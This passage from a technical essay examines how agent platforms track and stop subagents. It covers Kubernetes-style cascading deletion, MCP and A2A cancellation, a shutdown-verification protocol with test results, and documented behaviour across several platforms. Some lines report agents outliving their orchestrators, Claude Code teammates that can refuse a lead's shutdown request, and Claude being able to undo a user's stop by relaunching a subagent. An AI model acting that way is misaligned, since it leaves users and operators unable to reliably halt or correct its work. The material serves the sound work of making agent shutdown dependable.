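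When the platform has a record but doubts it, a rough calculation can help it decide whether to kill C. Suppose C's work would cost $200 to replace, C costs $5 an hour to run, and someone will investigate within eight hours. Killing C wrongly loses $200, and keeping it unnecessarily wastes $40. If *p* is the probability that C is still needed, keeping it is cheaper when 200*p* is greater than 40(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is above one in six. With these numbers, the platform should keep C unless it is fairly sure that nobody needs it. If C could delete the shop's customer records, the $40 would be far too low and the answer would change.

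Pausing C avoids most of both losses. The platform would stop C's process, suspend its access rights and keep its session and files until someone decided what to do. C might still leave a half-finished change behind, but it could resume later.

The platform could also reduce the number of doubtful cases by keeping a permanent list of deleted agents' UIDs. The Kubernetes collector treats a deleted owner the same as one that never existed, but this list would let an agent platform tell them apart. If C's owner is on the list, the platform can reclaim C as usual. If the owner's UID is neither on the list nor among the current records, the reference is probably damaged or forged, and the platform should pause C and alert someone.

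## Why deleting a record may not stop the work

Stopping T, the tester on the cloud machine, involves three events. The platform deletes T's record, T's process ends, and the work T started can no longer affect anything. Each can happen without the others, and each needs confirmation from a different place.

| Event | What it means for T | Who can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Record deletion | The platform no longer lists T | The platform |
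| Process exit | No program belonging to T is running | The cloud machine |
| End of effects | No message, scheduled job, access token or accepted request from T can still change anything | Every service T used |

The Kubernetes garbage collector deals only with records. The kubelet stops the processes, and Kubernetes has no general way to detect what those processes started elsewhere.

### A crashed process whose record remains

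According to Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle*, the kubelet by default restarts any container that stops. If a container keeps crashing, the kubelet waits 10 seconds before a restart, then 20, then 40, up to 5 minutes. The Pod keeps its record and UID throughout, so the crashes don't trigger cascading deletion.

If the Pod's settings forbid restarts, the Pod ends up in the Failed phase, and its record stays until a person or a controller removes it. One controller removes finished Pods, but only when their number exceeds a configured threshold. Suppose O ran in such a Pod and C's record named that Pod as its owner. After O crashed, C could keep running for minutes or months, depending partly on how many unrelated Pods had finished.

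An agent platform could use the same growing delays between attempts to resume O, but stop after a few attempts. If they all failed, it would delete O's record, which would start the cascade.

### How Kubernetes normally stops a Pod

When a user deletes a Pod in the ordinary way, the process ends before the record disappears:

1. The API server writes a grace period into the Pod's record, 30 seconds by default, and kubectl shows the Pod as "Terminating".
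2. The kubelet on the Pod's machine notices the change. If a container has a `preStop` hook, a command to run before shutdown, the kubelet runs it.
3. The kubelet has the main process in each container sent a TERM signal, which asks the process to finish up and exit.
4. If anything is still running when the grace period ends, it receives a KILL signal, which a process can't ignore. A `preStop` hook that is still running gets 2 more seconds first.
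5. The kubelet marks the Pod as Succeeded or Failed and has the API server remove the record.

The wait can last longer than 30 seconds. If the kubelet restarts while waiting, the sequence begins again with the full grace period.

Kubernetes removes a Pod's record last, so a missing record normally means that the Pod's processes have ended. Cascading deletion relies on this. The collector deletes only records, but each Pod deletion starts these five steps on the machine running the Pod.

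### A deleted record whose process still runs

The sequence needs a working connection to the machine. If the machine becomes unreachable, its Pods enter a "Terminating" or "Unknown" state after a timeout, and their records remain. Kubernetes' *Force Delete StatefulSet Pods* lists three ways a record can then disappear. The kubelet can reconnect and finish the shutdown, a person or controller can delete the object that represents the machine, or a user can force the deletion.

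In a forced deletion, the API server removes the Pod's record without waiting for the kubelet. If the machine is reachable, the kubelet still kills the processes shortly afterwards. If it isn't, the deletion request doesn't reach the kubelet, and the Pod "may continue to run on the cluster indefinitely", according to the Kubernetes documentation.

According to the Kubernetes documentation, a user who force-deletes a Pod in a StatefulSet, whose Pods have fixed identities, is asserting that the Pod will never contact the others again. The cluster doesn't check this. If the user is wrong, the controller can create a replacement with the same identity while the original is still running. In a database, two Pods may then act as the same member, which can cause data loss. Deleting the object that represents the machine carries a similar risk, so the documentation advises it only when the machine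 is confirmed dead.

T could end up in the same state. Suppose its cloud machine loses contact with the platform, and someone clears the stuck entry by deleting T's record. C then asks for another tester, so two testers work on the same test account, but only one has a record. Foreground deletion doesn't help, because O's record can be removed once T's record is gone, even if T's process is still running. A single forced deletion can therefore make the whole shutdown look complete while T is still working.

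The platform should instead keep T's record and show its state as unknown. It can also limit how long that state lasts by having a small supervisor program on the cloud machine kill T after, say, ten minutes without contact from the platform. After ten minutes without contact, plus a safety margin, the platform could treat T's process as ended, provided the supervisor can be trusted. Users could still close their laptops, because the time limit depends on the connection between the cloud machine and the platform's servers.

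### What a stopped agent can leave behind

Even a confirmed process exit leaves out whatever T handed to other systems. Before it stopped, T might have done all of these:

- put a message in a queue, asking another service to run the full set of tests
- scheduled the tests to run again every night
- used its access token to create a second token, and given that one to a reporting tool
- asked the payment company to reserve $50 on a test card, which the company accepted

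None of these depends on T any more. The scheduler will start the tests tonight whether or not T exists, and the reporting tool can use its token until someone revokes it or it expires. The reservation is in another company's database, where the platform can't delete anything directly.

The platform can ask these services to cancel T's work. But a service may agree to cancel work without having stopped it, and the two main protocols for such requests permit this.

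### Cancellation in MCP and A2A

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that connects AI agents to tools and data. For ordinary requests, Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), part of the version dated 28 July 2026, recommends that a server that receives a cancellation stop the work, free the resources and send no response. The server may ignore the cancellation if it doesn't recognise the request, has already finished it or can't cancel it.

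The client gets no confirmation that the server has stopped. A server that stops as asked sends nothing, so the client can't distinguish this from a lost cancellation unless a late result arrives. Under the specification, the client should ignore late results.

Whether killing T's process also cancels its requests depends on the connection. Over HTTP, the server must treat a dropped connection as a cancellation, so killing T cancels its ordinary requests, as far as the server honours cancellations. When T uses a tool through the tool's standard input and output, it has to send a cancellation message, which it can't do once it has been killed.

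For long jobs, the Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* extension lets the server answer a request with a task identifier and continue in the background while the client periodically checks the status. Because the server has already answered the original request, a dropped connection no longer cancels the job. To request cancellation, the client has to send a separate `tasks/cancel` request, which the server must acknowledge but need not act on. After the acknowledgement, the task may still have the status "working", and it may end as "completed".

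The extension also lets a client stop tracking a task as soon as it has sent the cancellation. That suits a client that only needs to stop waiting, but an agent platform that did this would lose the identifier it needs to check whether the job ended. The same page recommends that clients save task identifiers in durable storage so that they can resume checking after a crash. The platform should save them in T's record, so that the cleaner can cancel T's tasks and follow their status after T has gone.

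A server may set a lifetime for a task, after which it may mark the task as failed and later delete it. This rule applies to the server's record of the task, so neither a failed status nor a missing task proves that the work has stopped, just as a missing Pod doesn't.

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard for agents from different developers to pass tasks to one another. Version 1.0 has a CancelTask operation, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. pub.dev's *cancelTask method*, the documentation for a client library, describes cancellation as an attempt that may fail because the task has already finished or doesn't support cancellation. Zhu and Wang read the A2A specification the same way.

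The word "canceled" in a reply can also mislead. Agno's *Cancel Agent Task*, which documents one implementation of A2A, says that this status acknowledges the intention to cancel and doesn't prove that an active worker has stopped. A2A Protocol's *Life of a Task* classes "canceled" as a final state from which a task can't restart. With Agno's implementation, the worker might therefore still be running when a platform reasonably concludes from the final state that the work is over. Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for Google's A2A interface, tells users to expect no more updates about a canceled task if the agent supports cancellation, but a lack of updates doesn't prove that the worker has stopped, because it could be running without sending any.

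These promises are weak for good reasons. A server can't take back an email it has already sent, and some tools can't interrupt a calculation. If a protocol required every server to stop immediately, those that couldn't would only send false confirmations. Still, Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested widely used agent frameworks and found that actions could take effect after a cancellation or timeout had been reported.

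### A shutdown that passes every check and still fails

In Zhu and Wang's example, a remote worker has two sources of authority, A and B. Reports of cancellation, token withdrawal and process exit are all correct, but together they can suggest, falsely, that the work has stopped. The queue had accepted A's message before any of them, so the worker can still turn the reservation into a real effect, such as a charge.

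Each report covers only part of what can still act. Zhu and Wang list the gaps for several kinds of evidence, and four of them apply to T:

| Evidence | What it establishes | What T's work could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation response | A service accepted or attempted the cancellation | Finish a job that was already under way |
| Process exit | One process ended | Start the nightly tests from the scheduler |
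| Token withdrawal | The issuer no longer accepts that token | Read data with the second token |
| One service's report that it has nothing left to do | That service is finished | Arrive there later in a message from another service |

Zhu and Wang consider each source of authority separately, because the worker's job for B should continue. A shutdown is complete when the withdrawn authority can't cause any new effects and the platform has accounted for every effect that authority caused during the shutdown. They call this state quiescence.

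### The shutdown steps

Their protocol has six steps, told here for the authority that the user gave O:

1. The platform retires the authority. Each authority has a version number, called an epoch, which goes up by one, say from 4 to 5. After that, nobody can issue or extend permissions under epoch 4. In the same operation, the platform freezes its list of the services involved and its list of messages in transit.
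2. The platform finds everything that is currently using epoch 4. A job that could run under P's authority is still on the list if it is using O's.
3. Each service installs a fence, a rule that rejects every later request made under epoch 4.
4. The platform accounts for each task, token and message. Each one must be at a known service, in transit, finished, blocked or switched to other authority.
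5. Each service signs a report that covers its fence, its remaining work, and the messages it has sent and received.
6. The platform compares the reports and reaches a verdict, which an independent checker can verify.

Retiring the authority and installing the fences can't happen at the same instant, because the services belong to different companies. With invented times, the payment company's part might go like this:

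| Time | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The platform retires epoch 4 | Nobody can issue new permissions under it |
| 1 s | T's queued message leads to a $50 charge | The company accepts the charge |
| 2 s | The company installs its fence | Later requests under epoch 4 will fail |
| 3 s | Another charge under epoch 4 arrives | The company rejects it |

The first charge stands. After installing the fence, the company must issue a receipt showing that it had already accepted the charge, and the shutdown can still succeed. A successful verdict therefore means that O's authority will cause no further charges. The user has to check the receipts to see which charges the company accepted before the fence.

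The platform has to track messages in transit separately. Suppose a queue service reports that it has nothing to send, then sends a message a moment later. The payment company reports that it has received nothing, just before the message arrives. Both reports were true when made, but together they suggest that no message existed. To prevent this, every message has an identifier, and the platform matches each send to exactly one outcome: acceptance, rejection by a fence, or expiry. Comparing totals wouldn't be enough, since one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.

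### Three possible verdicts

| Verdict | When it applies | Example after the user stops O |
|---|---|---|
| Quiescent | Every fence is in place, and the reports account for everything | The queue has rejected T's message, and the reservation has expired |
| Not quiescent | The evidence shows something that can still act, or an effect that broke the rules | T's message is still in the queue |
| Indeterminate | Evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory, with no proven problem | The payment company hasn't replied |

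A proven problem takes priority over missing evidence. If T's message is in the queue and the payment company hasn't replied, the verdict is "not quiescent", because the message alone is enough to prove it.

Only the first verdict counts as a successful shutdown. A timeout, a run of failed retries, or an agent's own statement that it has stopped can't turn either of the others into a success. Ordinary software often stops waiting after a timeout and reports the job as done, which would be especially risky here because a service that has lost its connection to the platform may still be working normally.

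### What the tests found

Zhu and Wang built a test program with 17 cases, and all 17 ended as they had specified in advance. In seven of them, a worker process tried to complete an effect under the withdrawn authority:

| What the platform had done | Cases | Late effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Cancelled the task and retired the authority | 1 | Accepted |
| Cancelled the task, retired the authority and installed a fence | 2 | Rejected in both |
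| Installed a fence, then restarted the record-keeping software | 1 | Rejected |
| Installed a fence while another process held an out-of-date copy of the records | 1 | Rejected |

In each of the first three rows, the worker scheduled the effect before the platform acted, and acknowledged the cancellation before presenting the effect. Only the platform's response differed, so the fence explains the rejections. The case without a fence matters most for agent platforms. Retiring O's authority blocks only new permissions, so work that already has permission can still proceed.

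The other ten cases covered missing evidence, work still open, messages in transit, effects accepted just before a fence, work with more than one source of authority, and attempts to misuse the records. Across all the cases, the program returned "quiescent" six times, "not quiescent" three times and "indeterminate" twice. The remaining six cases tested behavior other than the verdict, such as whether someone could reopen a closed message.

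A separately written checker agreed with the program on all 17 recordings. Zhu and Wang then altered recordings in 44 ways, for instance by moving a message's sending to after the authority's retirement. They recalculated the digital fingerprints each time, so a simple tampering check would have passed. The checker rejected all 44.

The results are good evidence that the program follows its own rules, including after a restart. They show little about how often real shutdowns fail or how well the protocol would work in practice, because everything ran locally with no outside service, the "effects" were log entries, and Zhu and Wang chose the cases themselves.

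### What the proofs assume

Zhu and Wang also prove, under nine assumptions, that the protocol never declares a shutdown complete when it isn't. They prove that it eventually reaches a verdict of "quiescent" by adding two more assumptions, roughly that every service eventually responds and that the remaining work is finite.

Some of the nine are ordinary requirements for careful software. Nobody can forge the signed reports, for example, and a crash never undoes a retirement or a fence. Three are much harder for an agent platform:

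- The platform's list includes every service and channel that work under O's authority could reach. If T found another way to contact the payment company, the proof says nothing about it.
- Every service that can accept an effect enforces a fence and can list what it accepted before the fence.
- Every task, token and message has a complete record of the authority behind it.

The second assumption depends on other companies. Zhu and Wang prove that if a service can neither list its remaining work nor enforce a fence, no method can always give the right answer, so the verdict has to be "indeterminate". An MCP server that offers only `tasks/cancel` probably falls into this group, because acknowledging a cancellation neither lists the remaining work nor enforces a fence. "Indeterminate" is likely to be the correct verdict for many stops today.

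An agent platform can improve on this without waiting for other companies. It could send all of T's requests to the payment company through its own gateway and keep the company's access key there. A fence at the gateway would then block every later request from T, as long as T couldn't get a key of its own. The fence wouldn't affect requests the company had already accepted. If T had set up a monthly test payment, the company would keep making it until someone cancelled it with the company.

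Short-lived access tokens help as well. If T's tokens last ten minutes and the platform renews them only while T's record is active, a token that nobody revoked will soon expire. But a service may check the token only when it accepts a job, and the job then continues after the token expires.

### What a cascade over records can certify

By itself, a completed cascade shows only that the records are gone. If O, C and T have all disappeared from the platform's list, the platform has found everything linked to O and removed the entries.

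The platform can also certify that the processes have ended, under two conditions. It must keep each agent's record until the agent's machine confirms the exit, and nobody can have forced a deletion. A finalizer can enforce the first condition. For the second, the platform should log every forced deletion and show it beside the result, so that operators can tell an agent that stopped from one whose record was removed.

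The cascade can cover some of the effects too, if the platform gives them records. T's nightly job, its second token and its $50 reservation could each have a record that names T as its owner and carries a finalizer. The platform would remove each finalizer only when the scheduler, the token issuer or the payment company confirmed that the item could no longer have any effect. If each record was also set to block its owner's deletion, stopping O in the foreground would leave O on the screen until all three had confirmed. If the payment company never replied, the reservation's record would stay, marked "unknown".

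The platform has to create such a record before T can use the service, for the same reason that it stores T's record before starting T. It can do this for requests that pass through the gateway, but not for a service that T reached in some other way. It also can't do this for a second message that the queue's consumer sent on T's behalf, unless that consumer also reports to the platform. Deleting every record therefore doesn't rule out either case.

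A cascade also cannot reverse actions that have already happened. If the payment company has already charged the card, someone has to request a refund. The record of the reservation would show which company to contact and which agent made the request, so the platform should keep a copy after the cascade finishes.

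## How agent platforms track and stop subagents today

Most of the platforms compared here record which agent launched which, and several can stop a whole tree of agents with one command. They differ most in what starts the cascade. Kubernetes starts it only when the owner's record is deleted, but agent platforms may start it after a stop command, a crash, a timeout or even a normal finish, and no two respond to exactly the same set of events. Nearly everything below comes from the platforms' own documentation, which describes intended behaviour. Users have reported leftover processes, so actual behaviour can differ.

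### What platforms record at launch

OpenClaw is an open-source agent platform that people mostly use through chat apps. According to OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, the default limits are five levels of subagents and five active children per agent. In theory, one main agent could have 3,905 active descendants (5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125), too many for a user to stop one at a time. A separate limit allows eight subagents to run at once, but OpenClaw's pages are inconsistent about whether it applies to each session or to the whole system.

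According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*, the platform keeps a record of each new subagent that includes the identity of the child's session and a field named `childAgentId`. The documentation calls this field the child's owner, but it isn't an owner in the Kubernetes sense. It appears to name the configured agent that the child's session belongs to, since different agents can have sessions with the same short key. Other fields, such as `parentSessionKey`, link the child to the session that launched it. The records are in an SQLite database on disk, so they survive a restart.

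The session identity plays the same role as a Kubernetes UID, so an old command to stop T can't affect a new session that reuses T's key.

Claude Code makes a similar check on messages. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, each subagent has an ID and may have a name. If Claude sends a message to a name that a newer subagent has taken, Claude Code doesn't deliver it and reports which agent now has that name. Claude Code stores each subagent's conversation in the session's folder, in a file named after the subagent's ID. The terminal shows nested subagents as a tree, with a count of descendants beside each one, so a user could see T even though C launched it.

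Cloudflare, which hosts agents on its own network, records the parent-child link on both sides. In Cloudflare's *Sub-agents*, a parent can list its children from a registry, and each child has a `parentPath` that lists its ancestors from the top down. The path contains names and types but no unique identifier, so it would not distinguish a new orchestrator with O's old name from the original O. This matters less than in Kubernetes because deleting a Cloudflare agent also deletes its descendants, so few stale paths should remain.

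Two other systems keep the link only in memory. Jido, an agent framework for the programming language Elixir, stores a reference to the parent in the child's state and copies it to a table that disappears when the Jido instance stops. Hermes Agent, made by Nous Research, gives the program that launches a subagent a handle. The program must present this handle to check on or cancel the subagent. According to Nous Research's *Public Subagent Lifecycle API*, a forged handle gives no access, and Hermes keeps the records for one hour.

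Hermes subagents are threads inside the main process, so when that process ends, they disappear along with these records. This makes losing the records less serious. But T runs on a cloud machine and would survive a crash that erased such a record, so the design suits only subagents that run in the same process as their parent.

Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, also has an explicit link. Codex SDK's *Codex.Subagents*, the documentation for a third-party library, describes a function that lists the child threads of a given parent. (A thread here is a stored conversation.)

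### What starts the cascade

OpenClaw has several ways to stop an agent, and they don't all reach its children:

- **Stopping a particular run** cancels the subagents associated with that run, and their descendants.
- **Typing `/stop` in the chat** stops all the session's current work, clears its queues and cancels its active subagents at every level.
- **`chat.abort` with a run's identifier** works like stopping that run.
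- **`chat.abort` without an identifier** stops no subagents.

If O finishes or times out, its subagents also continue. A program that sends a plain `chat.abort` to O would leave C and T running, while a user who typed `/stop` would end both. The two commands look similar, so developers building on OpenClaw can easily confuse them.

A stop order also cancels any pending retry that would have restarted the stopped work under a new identifier. It ends the commands that the subagents started, except those started with `background: true`. That flag lets a user keep a test web server running after stopping the agent that launched it.

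Temporal has the opposite default for an orchestrator that finishes. It runs long programs, called workflows, and saves their progress so that they can continue after a crash. One workflow can start another as its child. Temporal's *Parent Close Policy* lists three settings for what happens to a child when its parent completes, fails or times out:

- `Terminate`, the default, ends the child by force.
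- `Request Cancel` asks the child to stop, which gives it a chance to clean up.
- `Abandon` leaves the child alone.

According to a reply in *Parent and child workflow close policy*, a thread on Temporal's forum, it makes no difference why the parent closed. If O were a Temporal workflow that finished successfully while T was still testing, Temporal would terminate T. A developer who wants T to finish has to make O wait for it or choose another setting. Each child has its own setting, so R could have `Terminate` and C could have `Request Cancel`.

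Jido watches the parent's process, and by default the child shuts down when that process dies. This covers crashes, which don't start a cascade in Kubernetes. But Jido doesn't reconnect the children if the parent restarts, so a brief crash of O would end C and T unless someone had changed the default.

Ray, a system for running Python programs across many machines, also stops long-lived workers, called actors, when their parent dies. A program controls an actor through a handle, which it can copy and pass on. According to Ray's *Terminating actors*, an actor ends when the process that created it dies or when no copies of its handle are left in use. Suppose O created the shared indexing agent S as an actor and gave P a copy of the handle. O could discard its own handle without affecting P, but if O's process died, S would end even though P was still using it. Kubernetes would keep S in both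 cases if S's record listed both O and P as owners.

Ray has a separate mechanism for ordinary operating-system processes that an actor starts, such as a test run. Ray's *Lifetimes of a User-Spawn Process* describes two versions for Linux. By default, a worker kills only its direct child processes when it exits, and it can't kill any if it crashes. An optional setting handles crashes and deeper levels. With it, Linux hands orphaned processes to Ray's supervising program on that machine, which kills any child it finds except the workers it started itself. If a worker starts process A, A starts B, and B starts C, killing A passes B to the supervisor, and killing B passes it C. The supervisor starts killing these processes within 10 seconds of the worker's death.

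This applies the Kubernetes garbage collector's link-by-link method to processes. It would probably have caught the test runs that Cursor left behind, but it works only on one machine and is off by default.

Claude Code comes closest to the Kubernetes distinction between a crashed process and a deleted record. Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view* describes a supervisor, a background program that runs each background session in its own process and keeps a list of running sessions on disk. If a session's process exits unexpectedly, the supervisor normally restarts it. When the process stops or restarts, the background subagents Claude started there carry over to the session's next process. Deleting the session ends everything that carried over. Users can change a setting so that everything ends with the process instead.

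According to Anthropic, a user can kill all background subagents running in a session by pressing a keyboard shortcut twice within three seconds. Claude can't wake a subagent that the user stopped individually. If Claude sends it a message, Claude Code rejects the message and reports that the agent was cancelled. However, Claude could still effectively undo the stop by launching a new subagent for the same task.

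Cloudflare has two calls that reach all of an agent's descendants. `abortSubAgent` ends the running agents but keeps their storage, and the next call to the agent restarts it. `deleteSubAgent` also erases the storage. Neither gives the parent control of workflows that a child started, because Cloudflare tracks those only in the child's database. Scheduled tasks may also restart an aborted agent, because the top-level agent keeps the timer for all its descendants and wakes each one when its task is due. T's nightly test run, for example, would presumably restart T after somebody had aborted it.

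OpenAI's *Subagents* says users can ask Codex to stop a running subagent or close a finished one. The document doesn't state what happens to subagents when their parent stops, crashes or finishes. By default, Codex allows six open threads at once and only one level of subagents, which limits how many could be left running. In batch jobs that give each row of a table to its own subagent, each subagent also has a default time limit of 30 minutes.

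### Subagents that are meant to survive

Jido has the most developed arrangement for keeping a subagent after its parent dies. Besides `stop`, a child can have the setting `continue`, which lets it carry on silently, or `emit_orphan`, which also sends it a signal about the loss. If C had `emit_orphan` and O died, this would happen:

1. Jido clears C's reference to O, so C can no longer send O its results.
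2. It saves the old reference in a separate field, `orphaned_from`.
3. It sends C a signal that includes O's identifier and the reason for O's death.
4. C runs whatever code the developer wrote for this case, such as finishing its current edit and waiting.
5. A new orchestrator adopts C by its identifier, and C can report results again.

Adoption in Jido fails if the child has stopped running or already has a parent, so two orchestrators can't both take charge of it. Kubernetes has the same restriction, but its controllers also look for orphans with matching labels, while a new orchestrator in Jido has to name the child it wants. Jido also keeps a record of the former parent until the child is adopted, whereas orphaning deletion in Kubernetes removes the owner reference.

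Jido's documentation recommends leaving most children on `stop` and using the other settings only for long or important work. An orphan that nobody adopts keeps running.

A Ray developer can get a similar result with a detached actor, which can outlive its creator. In *Long-lived Ray actors*, a user on Ray's forum wants a web-scraping job to continue after its launch script finishes, and the suggested code creates a detached actor named `FooActor`. Someone has to destroy such an actor manually, which frees its name for reuse.

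Handing over a running subagent is harder in Claude Code's agent teams, an experimental feature in which one session leads several others. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the main session remains the leader for its lifetime, so a user whose lead plans badly can't promote C to lead or give C a new lead. With ordinary nested subagents, if T runs in the background and outlasts C, it reports to the main conversation instead. This can happen only in some non-interactive configurations, because in a normal terminal session C waits for T before finishing.

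OpenClaw's child agents can survive a restart of the whole platform. Before resuming one, OpenClaw checks its stored evidence of the user who originally approved the work against that user's current access. If an administrator has withdrawn that access, or changed the shared password the user connected with, the child does not resume, but its results so far remain available for inspection. This check covers OpenClaw's own sessions, but not a message that T left in another company's queue.

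### How platforms report an incomplete stop

OpenClaw treats a partial stop as an error. The reply to `/stop` shows how many subagents stopped and how many failed to, and the user can inspect the rest and try again. The documentation warns that an acknowledged request doesn't mean all the cleanup has finished.

OpenClaw does not stop a subagent if it can't determine who owns it, or if the recorded session identity conflicts with the current one. The reply contains `found: true` and `killed: false`, with an explanation. When OpenClaw is stopping several subagents at once, it reports any that fail these checks and continues with the rest.

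When an older record lacks a session identity, OpenClaw cancels the exact task the record names but doesn't guess which session to interrupt, reset or delete. This avoids disturbing the wrong subagent but can leave the intended one running, so it suits ordinary cancellations better than emergencies.

If OpenClaw has to cancel a child that it couldn't register properly, and the cancellation fails, it retries at most once. If it still can't confirm that the child has ended, it keeps counting the child towards the parent's limit, so the parent can't keep launching replacements while the originals may still be running. However, a run with no recorded end usually stops counting as active after two hours, or after its own time limit plus a short margin if that is longer, unless the platform can verify that something is still running it. A subagent separated from its records could therefore drop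 out of the active list while it was still working.

In Hermes, the cancel call requests that the subagent stop at the next safe point and returns `CANCEL_REQUESTED`. The calling program has to check again to confirm that the subagent has ended. A subagent in the middle of a slow operation could stay in the `CANCEL_REQUESTED` state for some time.

In Claude Code's agent teams, the lead sends a teammate a shutdown request, which the teammate can reject with an explanation. This is useful when the teammate is halfway through a set of edits and the lead doesn't know. Because the teammate can refuse, the request is not an emergency stop, but the user can stop a teammate directly by selecting it and pressing a key.

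Teams can also leave sessions behind in tmux, a program that keeps terminal windows running in the background. Claude Code stores the identifiers of those windows in its record of the team, but deletes the record when the main session ends. Anthropic advises users to list the tmux sessions and end the leftover one by hand.

An actor in Ray that is shutting down normally has 30 seconds by default to finish its cleanup before Ray kills it. Ray's record of a dead actor includes the cause of death and an owner's identifier. Cloudflare's abort and delete calls return no value, so the parent can't learn from them whether anything went wrong.

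### Agent Sandbox

Agent Sandbox is an official Kubernetes project for running isolated environments, and AI agents are one of its main intended uses. It uses owner references for the environments but not for the agents inside them.

Agent Sandbox's *Overview* describes the objects involved. A Sandbox stands for one Pod with a stable name and lasting storage. Starting a Pod from nothing takes time, so a SandboxWarmPool keeps some Sandboxes running in advance. A user or program that needs one creates a SandboxClaim, which adopts a Sandbox from the pool:

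```
SandboxClaim
└── Sandbox
    ├── Pod
    └── storage claims
```

The Pod is therefore running before anyone knows which agent will use it. This reverses the usual Kubernetes order, in which the owner exists before the object it owns, but the claim still exists before the agent starts work.

Each Sandbox can have a `shutdownTime`, a fixed time at which it expires. Without one, it stays until someone deletes it. When a Sandbox expires, the controller always deletes its Pod, and the `shutdownPolicy` determines what happens to the Sandbox's own record. `Retain`, the default, keeps the record and its storage and marks the record as expired. `Delete` removes the record, and the garbage collector then removes the storage.

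`Retain` keeps the owner's record and ends the Pod, which, despite its name, is nearly the reverse of orphaning deletion. Claims have a third option, `DeleteForeground`, which, judging by its name, should keep the claim's record until the Sandbox below it is gone.

A user can also suspend a Sandbox. The controller then terminates the Pod but keeps the Sandbox's record and storage, and resuming creates a new Pod with the same files. Suspending C's Sandbox would preserve the half-finished change on disk, but not anything held only in memory.

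The Agent Sandbox reference page lists no field in a Sandbox or a SandboxClaim for the agent that launched it. If C and T each had a claim, the two would look unrelated, and deleting C's claim would leave T running. But claims are Kubernetes objects with standard metadata, so whoever creates T's claim could add an owner reference to C's. The garbage collector would then delete T's claim after C's, with no change to Agent Sandbox.

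That would still not be enough if the agent ran somewhere else. Agent Sandbox's *Self-Hosted Sandboxes* explains how to combine the project with Anthropic Managed Agents, a hosted service. Anthropic runs the model and stores the conversation, while the customer's cluster only carries out the agent's commands. A small dispatcher program collects work from Anthropic's queue, claims a sandbox for it and attaches the session's identifier as a label. When the session goes idle, the worker exits and the controller deletes the sandbox.

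Deleting the sandbox early would interrupt the agent's commands, but the agent would still exist at Anthropic. If it tried to run another command, the dispatcher would presumably claim a new sandbox for it. To end the agent, the user has to stop its session at Anthropic, which a cascading deletion inside the cluster can't do.

### The platforms side by side

"Not stated" in the table means that the documentation cited here doesn't cover the point.

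| Platform | Recorded at launch, and where | What ends subagents | What can outlive the parent | How it reports an incomplete stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Session identity, child's agent and parent session, in a database | A stop order for the run or session | All children, if the parent finishes or times out | Error, with numbers stopped and failed |
| Jido | Reference to the parent, in memory | The parent's death, by default | Children set to `continue` or `emit_orphan` | Not stated |
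| Agent Sandbox | Claim, Sandbox and Pod, as Kubernetes objects; no launching agent | Deletion or expiry of the claim or Sandbox | Any sandbox under another claim | With `DeleteForeground`, the claim should remain visible |
| Claude Code | Subagent's ID, in the session's folder | Deleting the session, or a direct stop | Background subagents, if only the session's process stops | A teammate can refuse and give a reason |
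| Codex | Link from child thread to parent | A request to Codex | Not stated | Not stated |
| Cloudflare | Ancestors' names in the child; registry in a database | Abort or deletion of any ancestor | Possibly workflows that a child started | The calls return no value |
| Hermes Agent | Handle tied to the parent session, in memory | A cancel request, or the end of the process | Nothing, once the process ends | `CANCEL_REQUESTED` until the subagent has ended |
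| Temporal | Close policy for each child, in the saved workflow history | The parent's closing, for any reason | Children set to `Abandon` | Not stated |
| Ray | Owner's identifier, in the cluster's records | The creator's death, or loss of the last handle | Detached actors | Forced kill after 30 seconds |

### How the settings compare with the three deletion policies

Background deletion has the most equivalents. Jido's `stop`, Temporal's `Terminate` and Ray's default all end the children after the parent has ended. Unlike Kubernetes, they do this when the parent crashes or finishes normally, without anyone having to delete it. Temporal's `Request Cancel` also fits loosely, but it lets the child run its own cleanup before it stops. A Claude Code teammate can refuse to stop, which has no Kubernetes equivalent because a finalizer can delay a deletion but can't cancel it.

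Foreground deletion has fewer close matches on agent platforms. Apart from `DeleteForeground`, the closest match in OpenClaw is resetting a conversation. The platform first cancels the session's unfinished subagents, and if any of them fails to stop, it reports an error and leaves the conversation in place. Kubernetes would keep the owner marked as terminating and continue trying, whereas OpenClaw stops trying and leaves the user to retry. Temporal's *Child Workflows* describes another near match, the default setting `WAIT_CANCELLATION_COMPLETED`, which makes a parent that cancels a child wait until the child has finished cancelling. The setting applies only to cancellation, so it doesn't help when the parent has already closed.

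In Claude Code, the main conversation waits for the result of a "foreground" subagent but continues while a "background" subagent runs. These terms can mislead because neither describes what happens when someone stops the parent.

An OpenClaw stop order and a Cloudflare abort don't match any of the three policies, because neither deletes the parent's record. OpenClaw ends the work but keeps the conversations and results. Cloudflare ends the running agents but keeps their storage, so a later call can restart them. Both are closer to suspending a Sandbox, although OpenClaw doesn't automatically resume what a user has explicitly stopped.

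Temporal's `Abandon`, Jido's `continue` and `emit_orphan`, and Ray's detached actors are the equivalents of orphaning deletion. The main difference is that in Kubernetes the person deleting O chooses at that moment whether to keep its dependents, while in these three systems the developer normally chooses when the child starts, before anyone knows why the user will want to stop O.

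## Should agent platforms keep an explicit ownership graph?

An ownership graph links each subagent to the agents it works for. The case for keeping one has five premises:

1. Work that an orchestrator launched often keeps running after someone stops the orchestrator.
2. The person who stops the orchestrator usually wants that work to end.
3. Nobody can reliably find the work afterwards unless the platform recorded it at launch.
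4. The platform can record every launch.
5. By following the record, the platform can end the work.

If either of the first two claims is false, platforms have little to fix. The argument can still hold if the last two are only partly true, because a graph that covers most launches still lets the platform stop most of the work.

### Premise 1: launched work often outlives its orchestrator

The user reports from Factory, Claude Code and Cursor show that this happens. Khan tested a smaller version of it under controlled conditions, in six open-source agent frameworks and without a language model. In the cancellation test, Khan cancelled a run while a tool was working. The tool's only action was to add a line to a log, and in all six frameworks the line appeared after the framework had reported the cancellation. In three of them, the same tool stopped cleanly when Khan wrote it in a style that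 Python can interrupt.

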